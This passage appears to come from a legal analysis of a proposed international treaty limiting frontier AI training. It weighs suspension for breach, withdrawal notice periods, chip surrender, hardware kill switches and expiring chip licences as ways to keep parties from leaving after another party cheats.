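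Article XI does not make these remedies exclusive, and it does not mention suspension for breach. A could therefore argue that it still has its ordinary rights under Article 60(2)(c). The draft makes leaving the treaty very difficult, so a right to suspend it instead would be a serious gap.

Article XV requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal. During that period, the departing party must help the others confirm that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties.

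If A withdrew and obeyed Article XV, it would lack the means to train a frontier system. But if it suspended the whole treaty because of B's breach, it could argue that its duty to give up its chips was suspended too. An express bar on suspension would rule out that argument.

A party could get around a bar on suspension if withdrawing from the treaty were easier. Suppose the treaty kept Article XV's twelve months' notice but dropped the duty to surrender chips. Article XV lets each party decide for itself whether an extraordinary event has jeopardised its supreme interests, so A could cite B's illegal training run, give notice and train its own system a year later. Suspension usually requires three months' notice, so the bar would have delayed A by nine months.

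Under Finke's proposal the delay would be only one month. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The concern is that a state outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up, and the parties would then need time to stay ahead of it. A quick exit makes sense for that danger, but A could also use it to respond to B.

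Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would then normally prevent A from leaving. But arms control treaties usually permit withdrawal, so A might claim an implied right to withdraw. The parties should therefore expressly exclude withdrawal.

Even then, the limit might not last. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when the parties could safely relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for relaxing it, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state that expected the treaty to end could spend the last year preparing for a large training run. If B broke the limit a month before the end, a bar on suspension would hold A back for only that month. The treaty could extend automatically while an alleged breach remained unresolved.

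Scher and colleagues also suggest technical barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or chips could be designed to need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Key computers could be located in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the treaty.

Permanent switches would be risky, because either side might use them first in a crisis and keep its own clusters running. Expiring licences would suit a dispute over a breach better. The parties could refuse to renew B's licences until it complied, which would put pressure on B without a second training run. But an innocent state would need protection against unjustified refusals.

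The treaty could allow withdrawal but delay it when a party is responding to cheating. The Geneva Conventions and the Mine Ban Treaty postpone withdrawal during a war. An AI treaty could similarly postpone it until a council or court had ruled on the alleged breach and penalties had been given a fixed time to work. It could also provide that rapid progress by a state outside the treaty counts as an extraordinary event justifying withdrawal, but that another party's breach does not by itself.

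Any such delay has to be short enough for a threatened government to tolerate. Finke warns that violations are more likely when a treaty leaves too little room for national decisions. Ukraine's suspension of a treaty it could not leave during the war supports this.
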